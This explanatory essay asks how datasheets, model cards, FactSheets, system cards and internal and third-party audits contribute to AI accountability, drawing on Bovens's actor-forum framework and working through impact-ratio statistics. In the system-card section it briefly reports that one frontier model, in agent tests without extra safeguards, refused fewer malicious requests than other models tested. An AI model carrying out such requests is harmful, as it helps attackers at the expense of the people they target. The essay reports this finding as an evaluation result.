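# Documentation and audits in responsible AI: what they contribute to accountability

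## What the documents and audits are, and what accountability requires

Documentation and auditing are two of the main ways companies and governments try to make AI developers answerable to people outside the development team. Documents describe how developers built an AI system, what uses they intended and how it performed in tests. Audits check a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and end in a report. An artifact is any document, record or report made to show how an AI system was developed, how it behaves or how it was checked.

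Most of the documents now in use derive from a few proposals that researchers at Google, Microsoft, IBM and several universities made around 2018. Machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, was by then used in hiring, lending, medicine and policing. But it had no equivalent of the data sheet that comes with an electronic component, or of the declaration in which a manufacturer vouches for a product. The researchers proposed a datasheet for the dataset (the collection of examples), a model card for the trained model (the program that results) and a FactSheet for the finished service. Algorithmic auditing borrowed from finance, information security and investigative journalism. Nearly all these proposals list accountability among their aims, and whether they can achieve it depends partly on what accountability is.

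### An actor and a forum

Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which comes from the study of government, is precise enough to assess documents against. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, his 2007 article about the European Union, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

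The actor first tells the forum what it did and what resulted, and after a failure it usually has to offer a justification too. The forum then questions the actor, either about gaps in the information or about the conduct itself. Finally, the forum reaches a judgement, and the actor may face consequences if that judgement is negative.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because that possibility separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". He kept the wording loose ("may face consequences") because an ombudsman often has no power to punish anyone but can still get a wrong put right. The consequence can also come from a body other than the one that asked the questions. Many audit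 offices can only expose waste and suggest improvements, while parliament puts pressure on the minister. Bovens called this arrangement diagonal accountability. Outside auditors of AI companies often have similarly limited powers, but there may be no equivalent of parliament to act on their findings.

On this definition an artifact can supply the explanation and nothing else. A company that posts a document on its website has informed whoever happens to read it. Nobody in particular has to read it, the company need not answer questions about it, and a poor document may cost the company nothing. Bovens ruled out exactly this case. Openness gives forums the information they need, but it does not necessarily bring scrutiny by any specific forum, so he treated transparency as a prerequisite of accountability and no more. He also required that the actor feel obliged to come forward, whereas a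 company that writes a voluntary document decides for itself what goes in. (Some laws now oblige companies to write one.)

Publication may make people feel accountable even without an active forum. Bovens mentioned the school inspectors of the Netherlands and the UK, who put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet local principals increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. This observation from a footnote is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to rule out such an effect.

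Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, defined accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system, its behaviour and its potential impacts, which leaves open to whom. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separated accountability as a virtue, a quality people look for in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold an actor to account. A firm with conscientious staff and thorough records may well have the virtue even if no forum can hold it to account.

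### Datasheets

A model learns the flaws in its dataset. Amazon, for example, cancelled an automated hiring system after it amplified the gender biases of the technology industry. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) compares such a flaw to a faulty capacitor, whose effects spread through a circuit. Electronics firms deal with that problem by issuing a datasheet with every component, giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset, and people who downloaded one often could not tell whether it suited their purpose.

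The proposed datasheet is a set of questions for the dataset's creators, in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset:

- Motivation: why they made the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid for it.
- Composition: what each item represents (a photo, a person, a document), how many items there are, whether they are a sample and of what, what is missing, and whether the data identify people or reveal sensitive facts about them.
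- Collection process: how and when they obtained the data, who did the work and for what pay, and whether the people in the data knew, consented and can withdraw their consent.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what they did to the raw data, and whether they kept the raw version.
- Uses: what people have already done with the dataset, what else it could serve for, and the tasks for which nobody should use it.
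- Distribution: who will get it, in what form and under what licence.
- Maintenance: who looks after it, how to reach them, whether they will correct errors or delete items, and what becomes of old versions.

Gebru and colleagues wanted to give dataset users the information they needed to choose well and to make dataset creators think harder about what they were doing. They therefore proposed that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, and they did not want software to fill in the answers. They also worded the questions to discourage answers of just yes or no.

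The datasheet questions changed a lot during about a year of trials with product teams at two large US technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but product teams tended to avoid answering it, so the designers spread its contents across the other sections. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking outright whether a dataset complied with regulations and instead asked for facts from which a reader could work that out. These changes were sensible ways to get more answers, but they leave any legal judgment to the reader. Gebru and colleagues also said plainly that a datasheet is not meant to verify or prove what a dataset contains.

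### Model cards

A model card documents the next step, the trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it because researchers had found systematic errors in commercial systems for face detection, criminal justice and comment moderation only after the systems were in use and had already harmed people. Buyers had no way to find out beforehand. The card is one or two pages long and has nine sections. Its most important content is test results for separate groups of people, since a model can have excellent overall accuracy and still fail badly on a small group.

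"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model details section lists the makers (researchers at Google and the University of Toronto), the date, the version and the type of model. The intended use section lists light-hearted applications such as putting cartoon smiles on pictures, help for blind people, and automatic searches for smiling photos. It also rules out using the model to read emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos judged physical appearance rather than feeling.

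The factors section covers what might affect the model's performance. For smile detection, these factors include age, gender, race, skin type, camera and lighting. The card reports results only by age and gender because those were the labels available in CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and it notes this limitation. The metrics section explains which error rates the developers measured. A false negative rate is the share of real smiles that the model misses. A false discovery rate is the share of detected smiles that are not smiles. People differ on which error matters more. In a surveillance system, as Mitchell and colleagues pointed out, the people watching want few misses, while the people being watched want few false alarms. A card should therefore give all the rates and explain which ones the developers prioritized.

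Two short sections name the evaluation data and the training data, which are different parts of CelebA. The quantitative analyses give each error rate for each group and for combinations of groups, with 95% confidence intervals. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for any other group, so when the model classified an older man as smiling, it was often wrong. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate. A section on ethical considerations notes that the faces belong to public figures, and the caveats at the end repeat that nobody tested the model by race or skin type and that the data include only two gender categories.

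A buyer can conclude from these results that the model suits a program that picks out cheerful moments from a photo album, where the main aim is not to miss smiles, but is less well suited to use on a varied public. A second example card covers versions 1 and 5 of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, which is an argument for a new card with each release.

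Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would be read by many groups, including software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use a card "to pursue remedies". A card gives affected people material for a complaint, but the contact address it lists under model details is the developer's. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and they thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that standards could become strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They recommended using third-party audits alongside the cards.

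### FactSheets and system cards

People seldom use an AI model on its own. A translation service may combine separate models for speech recognition, translation and speech generation, from different suppliers and trained on different data. Bovens described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, and a composite AI service has the same difficulty. Good documentation for every component does not solve this, because safe components can combine into an unsafe system.

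IBM proposed documenting the whole service. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) models its form on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which is used in telecommunications, transport and other industries to give written assurance that a product meets a standard. The supplier runs the tests itself. The questions on a FactSheet cover the service's purpose, basic performance, safety (including fairness and explainability), security, and lineage, which is a record of data, models and versions detailed enough to reconstruct later what was running on a given day. Suppliers may add test results over time but not remove them, and a change to the service calls for a new version of the sheet.

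One of the sample sheets describes an invented fingerprint service that unlocks doors at call centres. Its fictional supplier admits that people with a history of manual labour will get worse results and have no mechanism for redress. On fairness, the supplier reports no systematic differences in a test on its own employees and other office workers in the building, but a test on office workers could hardly have found the problem with manual workers. The supplier answers the question about how it monitors the service for declining performance with only the word "Proprietary", which the rules of the form allow.

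Arnold and colleagues also worried that suppliers free to choose their own tests might pick conditions that made the service look good, so they wanted standard metrics and test conditions, precise enough for a customer to repeat the measurement. They proposed to keep FactSheets voluntary at first and expected suppliers to adopt them as they competed for customers' trust. They thought third-party certification would probably make sense only for the highest-stakes uses. The forum in their proposal most resembles the client on Bovens's list, whose sanction is to buy elsewhere. The call-centre worker at the locked door is not the client and cannot use that sanction.

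The system card grew out of the same dissatisfaction with documents about single models. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a prototype covering how Instagram ranks posts. Meta gave the example of an image classifier that may help flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another, so a card for the classifier explains neither system. The prototype was for ordinary users as well as experts. Meta conceded that constant changes to the system make any card out of date, that simplified wording can make an explanation wrong, and that too much detail would help attackers. It later published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram, and described each as having four sections, beginning with an overview of the system and an explanation of how it works. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), which proposes system cards for businesses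 that build on other firms' models, credits Meta with formalising the idea that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone.

The term "system card" has since come to mean a rather different document. When an AI company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, it now usually publishes a long technical report called a system card. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, describes such cards as reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Its summary covers tests of whether the model could help to make chemical or biological weapons or automate AI research, its skill at cyberattacks, its answers to harmful requests, and its conduct as an agent, when it carries out tasks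 on a computer by itself. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary that follows the numbering of Anthropic's next card, has a contents list in much the same order, with a subsection for a report by METR, an independent evaluator.

These cards come closer than a datasheet to explaining and justifying conduct in Bovens's sense, because they give reasons for a decision. Anthropic states that it treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, and that it therefore releases the model with the biological safeguards already applied to earlier models. Some results are unflattering. In agent tests without the commercial product's extra safeguards, the model refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model tested. But Anthropic wrote the Responsible Scaling Policy against which it largely measures the risk, and it also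 ran most of the tests and drew the conclusion.

### An internal audit, step by step

An audit adds a person whose job is to ask questions. Raji and colleagues developed a procedure for internal audits, in which a company's employees check a product before launch. They named it SMACTR after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Any audit needs criteria, and since AI had no agreed standards in 2020, they used the ethical principles many companies had announced for themselves.

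In one example, an imaginary consultancy called Company X has a client who wants photo booths that take the picture when the customer smiles. The company has committed to five principles, including privacy and non-discrimination.

In the scoping stage, the auditors read the product plan, look for similar products elsewhere and ask who might be harmed. They write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact. The stakes look low for the photo booth, which may fail to respond to some customers.

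Next, in the mapping stage, the auditors list everyone involved in the product, interview engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a design can fail and ranking them. They already find problems that aren't obvious from a glance at the product. The design excludes autistic people and people from cultures with other customs about smiling in photographs, and its failures will fall more heavily on them.

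The auditors then use a checklist to collect the documents that the product team should have produced. If any are missing, the auditors can require the team to write them or do so themselves. The auditors learn from the smile detector's model card that somemight misuse the model by taking a smile to mean happiness. They learn from a datasheet for CelebA that the photographs are fairly balanced between women and men but skewed by age, with about 78% of the faces aged 45 or younger.

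Testing follows the ranking of risks. The auditors feed the model images chosen to confuse it and find that it performs worse for groups with few examples in the data, which puts the non-discrimination principle at risk. They also mark privacy as a risk because a face is biometric data. A chart combines the likelihood of each failure with its severity.

In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers agree on a plan. They might train a new version on more varied faces, treat a smile as a good pose instead of a sign of feeling, leave the smile trigger off unless the customer switches it on, and reassure users about how their pictures are stored. The auditors file the full trail of documents and write a summary report, and Company X could approve the product once the conditions are met. In a parallel example, a tool screens reports of child abuse. The company might stall or cancel that project,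 because a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may lead to a child's death.

This procedure has more of the parts of Bovens's relation than any of the documents alone. The product team has to explain itself, the auditors can question it and demand missing papers, and the company's leadership can refuse to launch. But all of this happens inside one company, and the auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledged this, warned that audits could turn into reputation management, and noted that in finance, aviation and pharmaceuticals internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks. They also left others to settle the hard question of how close to equal a model's performance must be across groups.

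### Who audits, what they examine and what they may see

Third-party audits are done by people independent of the developer. Some developers cooperate, usually under a contract or similar agreement that sets what the auditors may examine and publish. METR's work on Mythos 5.2, for example, was done with Anthropic's cooperation and appears separately in Anthropic's system card. Other audits are uninvited, such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of three commercial programs that infer a person's gender from a photograph. They found near-perfect results for lighter-skinned men, but error rates of up to 33% for darker-skinned women. Uninvited auditors can choose their own questions and publish without permission, but they generally have to wait until the product is on the market, when it may already have done harm. Internal auditors can step in earlier, but their reports may never be released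 outside the company.

Audits also differ in what they examine. A system audit tests what a product does, while an organisational audit examines how an organisation makes decisions, including whether it has set goals, who checks them, and whether anybody manages the serious risks. Internal auditors in finance routinely do this second kind of audit, usually with free access to records and staff. For a company that sells hiring software, a system audit would measure how the software treats women and men. An organisational audit would look at whether the company makes that measurement before every release, who can stop a release, and what happened after the last bad result. The two audits can reach different conclusions, because a company with exemplary procedures may still have a biased product, and one with poor procedures may have a fair product through luck.

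What auditors can find depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and look at the outputs. For hiring software, they could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's first name and compare the scores. This can reveal a difference in treatment but not its cause. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its internal activity as it processes a CV, so they can trace which features of the CV moved the score.

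Even white-box access does not include the training data, the design documents or conversations with the engineers. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2020 that external auditors could reach only a model's outputs, because companies often protect training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. They saw greater access as the chief advantage of internal audits. Their description fits external auditors working without the developer's agreement, but those with a contract see what the developer has agreed to show them.

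### A worked example: the impact ratio

One common calculation in audits of hiring tools needs only a count of who applied and who got through. Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that the software selects 80 of the men and 32 of the women. The selection rate for men is 80/200, or 40%. For women it is 32/100, or 32%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group, which here is the men:

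impact ratio for women = 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80

A woman's chance of selection was thus four-fifths of a man's. Four-fifths is the threshold in a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978 for employment tests. If a group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies would generally regard the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anybody intended it. The tool in the example is exactly at the threshold, so its gap would not generally count as evidence of adverse impact under this rule. If it had selected 31 women, the ratio would have been 0.775, below the threshold.

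A low ratio does not prove unlawful discrimination, and a high ratio does not rule it out. An employer with a low ratio may be able to show that its selection criteria are necessary for the job. Arnold and colleagues cited the rule, which they called the 80% rule, as an example of a threshold that nobody should apply without considering the context.

The result also depends on how the auditor groups people. Mitchell and colleagues recalled the case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed lawsuit against General Motors in 1976 over discrimination against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories, but overlooked that the women were white and the Black workers were men. An impact ratio can hide the same kind of discrimination. Suppose the 100 women in the example are 50 white and 50 Black applicants, the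 tool selects 24 of the white women and 8 of the Black women, and white and Black men are both selected at a rate of 40%. The tool still selects 32 women, so the impact ratio for women is still 0.80. But white women now have the highest rate of any group, 48%, while Black women have a rate of 16% and an impact ratio of 0.33.

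## Arguments for and against relying on documents and audits

A datasheet or model card might improve an AI system even if no forum asks about it, for instance because a buyer reads it and chooses a safer product. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) collected reasons people give for expecting such benefits. They reviewed 37 proposals for documenting AI, including datasheets, model cards and FactSheets, and 22 papers with evidence on how people write and use documentation. They identified four ways documentation could improve governance, meaning both how a company manages the risks of its AI and how outsiders oversee it.

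### Four routes from a document to a better system

Documentation can inform the people who later use a dataset or a model. Winecoff and Bogen give the example of a dataset that follows patients' health over a year. A team that wants to predict how patients will do over time needs to know how reliable the dates are, while a team that only sorts patients into broad groups can mostly ignore them. A datasheet can prevent a bad prediction model only if its writers correctly describe how they assigned the dates, and the later team finds the datasheet, understands it, and is free to choose other data or correct for the problem. The same steps apply to legal limits. A team that doesn't know that some data came from people who never consented may train a model on it and only then learn that company policy forbids this.

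A document, even an incomplete one, can also help teams work together, since no single group oversees an AI system from start to finish. Designers often prefer to talk to data scientists directly, and many practitioners only skim a document before asking for a meeting. For the document to help, it has to lead them to a better question, someone who knows the answer has to be available, and the answer has to arrive early enough to affect the design. This is much harder between companies, because a firm that builds on another firm's model often has nobody to ask about what the document leaves unclear.

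Several frameworks aim to make people think about ethics as they write or read a document. A form that asks about sensitive information may lead a developer to consider privacy for the first time. To protect it, the developer must also recognise the danger, work out what to do about it and have the authority to do it. In one study from the review, practitioners with access to a dataset's documentation were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted, but those with and without access struggled to make concrete plans.

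Finally, documentation might improve development practice. Developers who have to justify their choices in writing may choose more carefully, and a record of failed attempts can save colleagues from repeating them. Some companies could also set up a form so that a certain answer automatically schedules a review. Auditors who examine how a company makes decisions rely on its records even more than auditors who test a model, because testing a model cannot show who approved it or why. All this requires staff to write things down as they work, before they forget the details, and other parts of the company to use what they wrote.

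Winecoff and Bogen found these theories compelling, but they found only limited evidence directly linking documentation to better outcomes, so the four routes are still hypotheses. One reason is that 26 of the 37 frameworks in their list of publications, including datasheets and model cards, were evaluated only by a feasibility analysis, in which somebody fills in the document for a real or invented system. Another four had no evaluation at all. A feasibility analysis can show that people are able to complete a form, but not that anybody acted differently afterwards. Most of the empirical studies looked at a single point in time. They report many obstacles inside companies, such as a lack of time and credit for writing documents, but few trace the effects of documentation through to outcomes.

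### From seeing a system to governing it

Other writers doubt that even good documents would lead to accountability. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) examines the assumption, behind many calls for transparency, that observing a system produces insight and that this insight gives people the knowledge to govern the system and hold it to account. The paper describes ten limitations of the transparency ideal. Several concern the step from seeing a system to understanding it, and others concern the step from understanding it to governing it.

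People can see everything in a system and still not understand it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers of such image recognition systems could not say exactly where the errors arose, although they had complete access to the designs. Many presumed that the training photographs included too few Black faces. Even the full code and all the training data would show only how a system worked at one moment, and a system that keeps learning may soon behave differently. A company can also use disclosure to hide things. Ananny and Crawford gave the example of an organisation that has to share its records and prints them all on hundreds of reams of paper, so that readers run out of time before they find anything incriminating.

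Understanding a system does not give anyone the power to act. Publicity can shame an organisation into changing only if it is vulnerable to shame. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far withstood demands for transparency, partly because information often cannot be traced to its source once it has entered their market. If bad practices continue after exposure, the public may simply become more cynical. Transparency also leaves a lot of work to individuals, who have to find the information, interpret it and compare systems, much like the perfectly informed shoppers of economic theory, whom Ananny and Crawford called a persistent fiction.

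They concluded that looking inside a system is sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient, and that accountability also requires looking at the people and institutions around it. Bovens had earlier reached much the same conclusion, treating transparency as only a prerequisite for accountability. Their argument, which rests on concepts and examples, refutes the view that disclosure is enough. It does not show how often disclosure fails in practice or whether companies would behave worse without it.

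It also does not account for records that become useful later. A snapshot of a changing system may be of limited use to someone who wants to understand the system today, but a court needs one to establish which version rejected a loan application on a certain day and what the lender knew about it. Arnold and colleagues designed the lineage section of the FactSheet to allow this kind of reconstruction. Winecoff and Bogen noted that written reasons for design decisions can help people contest the way an AI system has treated them. A record can therefore make later liability possible even if nobody reads it at the time, as long as the company keeps it and the injured person can obtain it.

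The prospect of liability may also make records worse. Winecoff and Bogen thought it plausible that staff avoid writing down potential harms in case outsiders obtain the document and use it against the company, though they had no direct evidence of this. If they are right, companies have the most reason to avoid writing the records that would be most useful in court, unless a law requires those records.

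### Who reads the documents

In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argued that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to examine it and question what they find. They drew on Kolkman's two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models in government and the analytics industry.

The UK government's 2050 Calculator models energy use and emissions. Its developers published it as open source so that anyone could inspect the details, but noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to challenge the results, because the openness made the model seem credible. If they were right, transparency can reduce scrutiny. But this was only their impression, and there was no closed version for comparison.

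Another model, Pensim2, had external reviewers, including the US Congressional Budget Office. The office was well placed to check Pensim2 because it used the same type of model, a dynamic microsimulation. For that reason, Kemper and Kolkman thought the office was unlikely to question whether this was the right type of model. The people most competent to review a system often share its assumptions. Even a Pensim2 developer who worked with the model's parameters had no idea how anyone had arrived at them.

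These were conventional government models, and many more people use AI products, but the wider public still seems to be a small audience for the documents. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 people who work on AI policy. Of the users, 29% knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 73% of the builders and 68% of the policymakers. The figures for model cards were almost the same. When asked about an AI tool they used, 121 of the 400 respondents could not say whether independent audits of it were available. The survey recruited most users and builders through a paid online platform and most policymakers through personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold for these groups in general, but the gap between users and the other two groups is large.

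A system card may not need many readers, though. A journalist, researcher or official can read one on behalf of thousands of people who never will. Even an imperfect card can be useful to such a reader, because a list of the tests a company ran also suggests which tests it skipped and what to ask about next. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) proposed another format for documenting datasets, first aimed at a broad mix of experts and non-experts. After testing prototypes, the designers separated the users of a finished product from "agents", who can decide how they or others use a dataset. Agents may have no technical expertise, but they can often call on somebody who does. The designers limited the cards' intended audience to agents with access to such expertise, and recommended other kinds of explanation, built into the product, for its users.

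Because agents differ a great deal, Pushkarna and colleagues designed the cards as boundary objects, a term from the sociology of science for things that several groups can use together although each reads them differently. A record about a medical dataset can work this way. In one project that Winecoff and Bogen described, machine learning experts cared most about what the dataset contained, while healthcare experts concentrated on the diagnoses and on how the data was produced. Neither group has to master the other's field, and because both refer to the same record, a doctor who notices that two clinics diagnose a disease differently can point to the entry that the engineers need to reconsider.

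The layout of a Data Card supports this. Each row starts with a short summary and becomes more detailed from left to right, so a lawyer can stop early and an engineer can read on. Pushkarna and colleagues warned that without such help, the person who understands the dataset best makes the decisions and the others defer. They also observed that readers' questions became more specific over time, and came to see transparency as something people reach by continuing to ask and answer questions. That is close to the questioning stage of Bovens's definition. However, a boundary object suits groups that want to cooperate. A company and a regulator may want different things, and a document that each can read in its own way might let them put off a disagreement they ought to settle.

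Writing a document can help its writers even if nobody else reads it. Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams at a large technology company on 22 Data Cards, and in their case studies the writers discovered ways to improve their own datasets. For example, they realised that they should find out why so many values were unknown, and that the team needed to agree on the vocabulary it used for labelling. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the designers of the cards, who did not measure whether the datasets or the resulting models got better.

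The benefit also depends on a person doing the writing. Winecoff and Bogen described a trade-off in automating this work. Filling in one detailed framework took two to three hours, not counting the time needed to gather the information, and a large organisation may have thousands of datasets and models. Software can save much of this time and keep the documents up to date. But a developer who lets software answer the questions has no need to think about them, and software can't easily reconstruct why people made a decision.

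### Audits and the comfort they give

An audit guarantees that documentation has at least one reader, but Power (1999) argued in *The Audit Society* that audits can become rituals that comfort everyone involved whether or not they reveal much. Power, an accounting scholar, was writing about the spread of auditing through public and private organisations, well before the current debate over AI. People increasingly expected more of audits than audits could deliver. Organisations formalised their work so that auditors could examine it. Audits also brought in values of their own, often with unintended and harmful effects on the organisations.

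In AI, a company that knows its auditors will look for a completed bias test has a good reason to complete one, but no extra reason to choose the test most likely to find a problem. Its staff may then spend their time on what the auditors check and neglect risks that are hard to record on a form. A buyer who knows only that the product passed an audit will still feel reassured.

Something similar seems to have happened with corporate ethics programmes. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* describes a study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of the 1994 Fortune 1000. Most firms had adopted low-cost measures such as ethics codes, but they varied widely in how far they implemented them, and the codes were often largely symbolic. The researchers concluded that such programmes depend heavily on support from the rest of the organisation.

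Power's thesis has had critics, including Power himself. Power (2000), in *The audit society - second thoughts*, conceded that many of the claims needed more empirical support, and that it was still necessary to show that the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon. Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, disputed the thesis while acknowledging its extraordinary success for an academic paper about auditing. Power (2022), in *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, asked how the themes of *The Audit Society* should change now that digital technology has blurred the line between accounting and surveillance. So the book gives good reasons to be suspicious of an audit, but it does not show that any particular audit is an empty ritual.

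A superficial audit and a thorough one can look identical from the outside, since both can end in a favourable report. If the auditor would have approved the system even if it were bad, the audit provides only comfort. A superficial audit may still have one advantage over no audit, because it leaves a dated report with somebody's name on it. If the system later causes harm, people can ask the auditor how the report missed the problem, provided that some forum can demand an answer.

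### Social problems in a technical form

Engineers handle complicated systems through abstraction, treating each component as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Critics of relying on documents and audits think this habit carries over into responsible AI, where what engineers ignore may be what causes harm. The impact ratio, for example, doesn't count people the job advertisement deterred from applying or measure how the employer treated the people it hired. Nor does it show whether an employer should use software to rank applicants at all.

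*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) found this pattern in 27 AI ethics toolkits, which included software, guides and group activities. The toolkits mostly presented ethics as technical work for individual technical staff. Many also called for involving a wider range of people, but with few exceptions they gave no guidance on how to do so, or on what to do when a manager or a deadline stands in the way. Wong and colleagues chose the toolkits for variety from an English-language search in 2021, so the sample does not represent all such tools. They also studied the toolkits' instructions, not how people used them.

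Ruster made a related argument based on a literature review, which identified four common barriers to responsible AI: the perception that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the division of work into modules and supply chains, and organisational culture. To compare barriers with remedies, Ruster used a framework that sorts interventions by what they change, from an organisation's purposes, through its rules and incentives, down to the settings of an algorithm. Technical remedies appeared at only some of these levels, although there were barriers at all of them.

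Designers of documents and audits can include social questions if they want to. Datasheets already include questions about pay and consent, and the auditors of the imaginary photo booth identified whom its design would exclude before they tested the model. The objection is harder to answer when it concerns acting on the findings. An engineer may conclude from a datasheet that the company should drop a product, but adding questions to the datasheet will not give the engineer the authority to drop it.

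### Conditions that evidence can check

The four routes and the objections to them depend largely on facts that researchers can investigate. Together they imply the following conditions for an artifact to contribute to accountability:

- The record is accurate. It includes unflattering results and describes the version of the system that people actually use. Researchers can compare documents with the systems they describe and count what is missing.
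- A bad system would have failed. This depends on the tests, the amount of data and the auditor's access, and statisticians can work out how likely a given audit is to miss a serious flaw.
- A competent reader examines it. Surveys can show whether the intended readers open the document, and experiments can show whether they understand it and decide better because of it.
- The reader is independent. An auditor should not depend on the developer for income or future access and, as the Pensim2 review suggests, should not share all of its assumptions either. Researchers can compare the findings of auditors who have different ties to the companies they examine.
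- Somebody inside the company can act on what the document or audit reveals. Interviews with staff can show who has been able to delay or change a product, and who has tried and failed.
- Somebody outside can impose consequences. A regulator, a court or a large customer has to be able to demand an explanation and make a bad one costly. The best evidence for this is what companies did after an unfavourable finding, and what happened to those that did nothing.

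## What an audit can establish statistically, and with what access

The hiring tool in the earlier example selected 80 of 200 men and 32 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80. That figure is exact for those 300 people, but an employer or a regulator usually wants to know how the tool treats applicants in general, of whom these 300 are only a sample. If a slightly different group of women had applied, the tool might have selected 26 of them, or 38, and the ratio would have been 0.65 or 0.95.

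### The margin of error around an impact ratio

Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. For a ratio of two rates, an auditor can work with the ratio's natural logarithm, whose sampling errors are more symmetrical than the ratio's own. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), a review of methods used in discrimination cases, recommends the logarithm for small samples and the plain ratio for larger ones.

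The standard error measures how much the logarithm would typically vary from one sample to the next. It depends on how many people in each group applied and how many got through:

standard error = √(1/32 − 1/100 + 1/80 − 1/200) = √0.02875 ≈ 0.170

The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of that, from about −0.555 to 0.109, which converts back to ratios of 0.57 to 1.12. The data are therefore compatible with a tool that selects women at little more than half the rate of men, and also with one that slightly favours women. Almost three-quarters of the total under the square root comes from the women, so data on another 100 women would narrow the interval more than data on another 100 men.

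The interval narrows as the data grow, but only with the square root of the number of applicants, so halving its width takes roughly four times as many. If the selection rates stay at 40% and 32%, the intervals are:

| Men who applied | Women who applied | 95% interval for the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.57 to 1.12 |
| 800 | 400 | 0.68 to 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.77 to 0.83 |

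With 1,200 applicants, the interval no longer includes 1, and the auditor can conclude that chance alone is unlikely to explain the women's lower rate. Even with 30,000 applicants, the auditor cannot tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.80. Large differences can be established with far fewer applicants. In the earlier breakdown by race, the tool selected 24 of 50 white women and 8 of 50 Black women, a ratio of 0.33. The interval runs from 0.17 to 0.67, so 100 applicants are enough to show that the ratio is well below 0.80.

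An auditor who ignores the interval and only compares the ratio with 0.80 will raise false alarms. Even if the tool selected 40% of both sexes in the long run, one sex's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's in about one in seven samples of 200 men and 100 women. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. The tool selected 32% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 0.80, which is right at the threshold. It rejected 68% of the women and 60% of the men, a ratio of 1.13, which is well below 1.25, the usual rule of thumb for harmful outcomes.

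The four-fifths rule may not last, though the sampling error is the same whatever threshold the law uses. The US Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that federal guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind the guidelines that contain the rule, according to the National Law Review, but had not done so by July.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor assumes that the system complies, as a court presumes innocence, and rejects that assumption only if the results would be very unlikely were it true. Failing to reject it does not show that the system complies. This matters most when data are scarce. If the hiring tool selected women at four-fifths the rate of men, only about a quarter of audits with 300 applicants would find a statistically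 significant difference. The rest would report no significant difference, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence of compliance.

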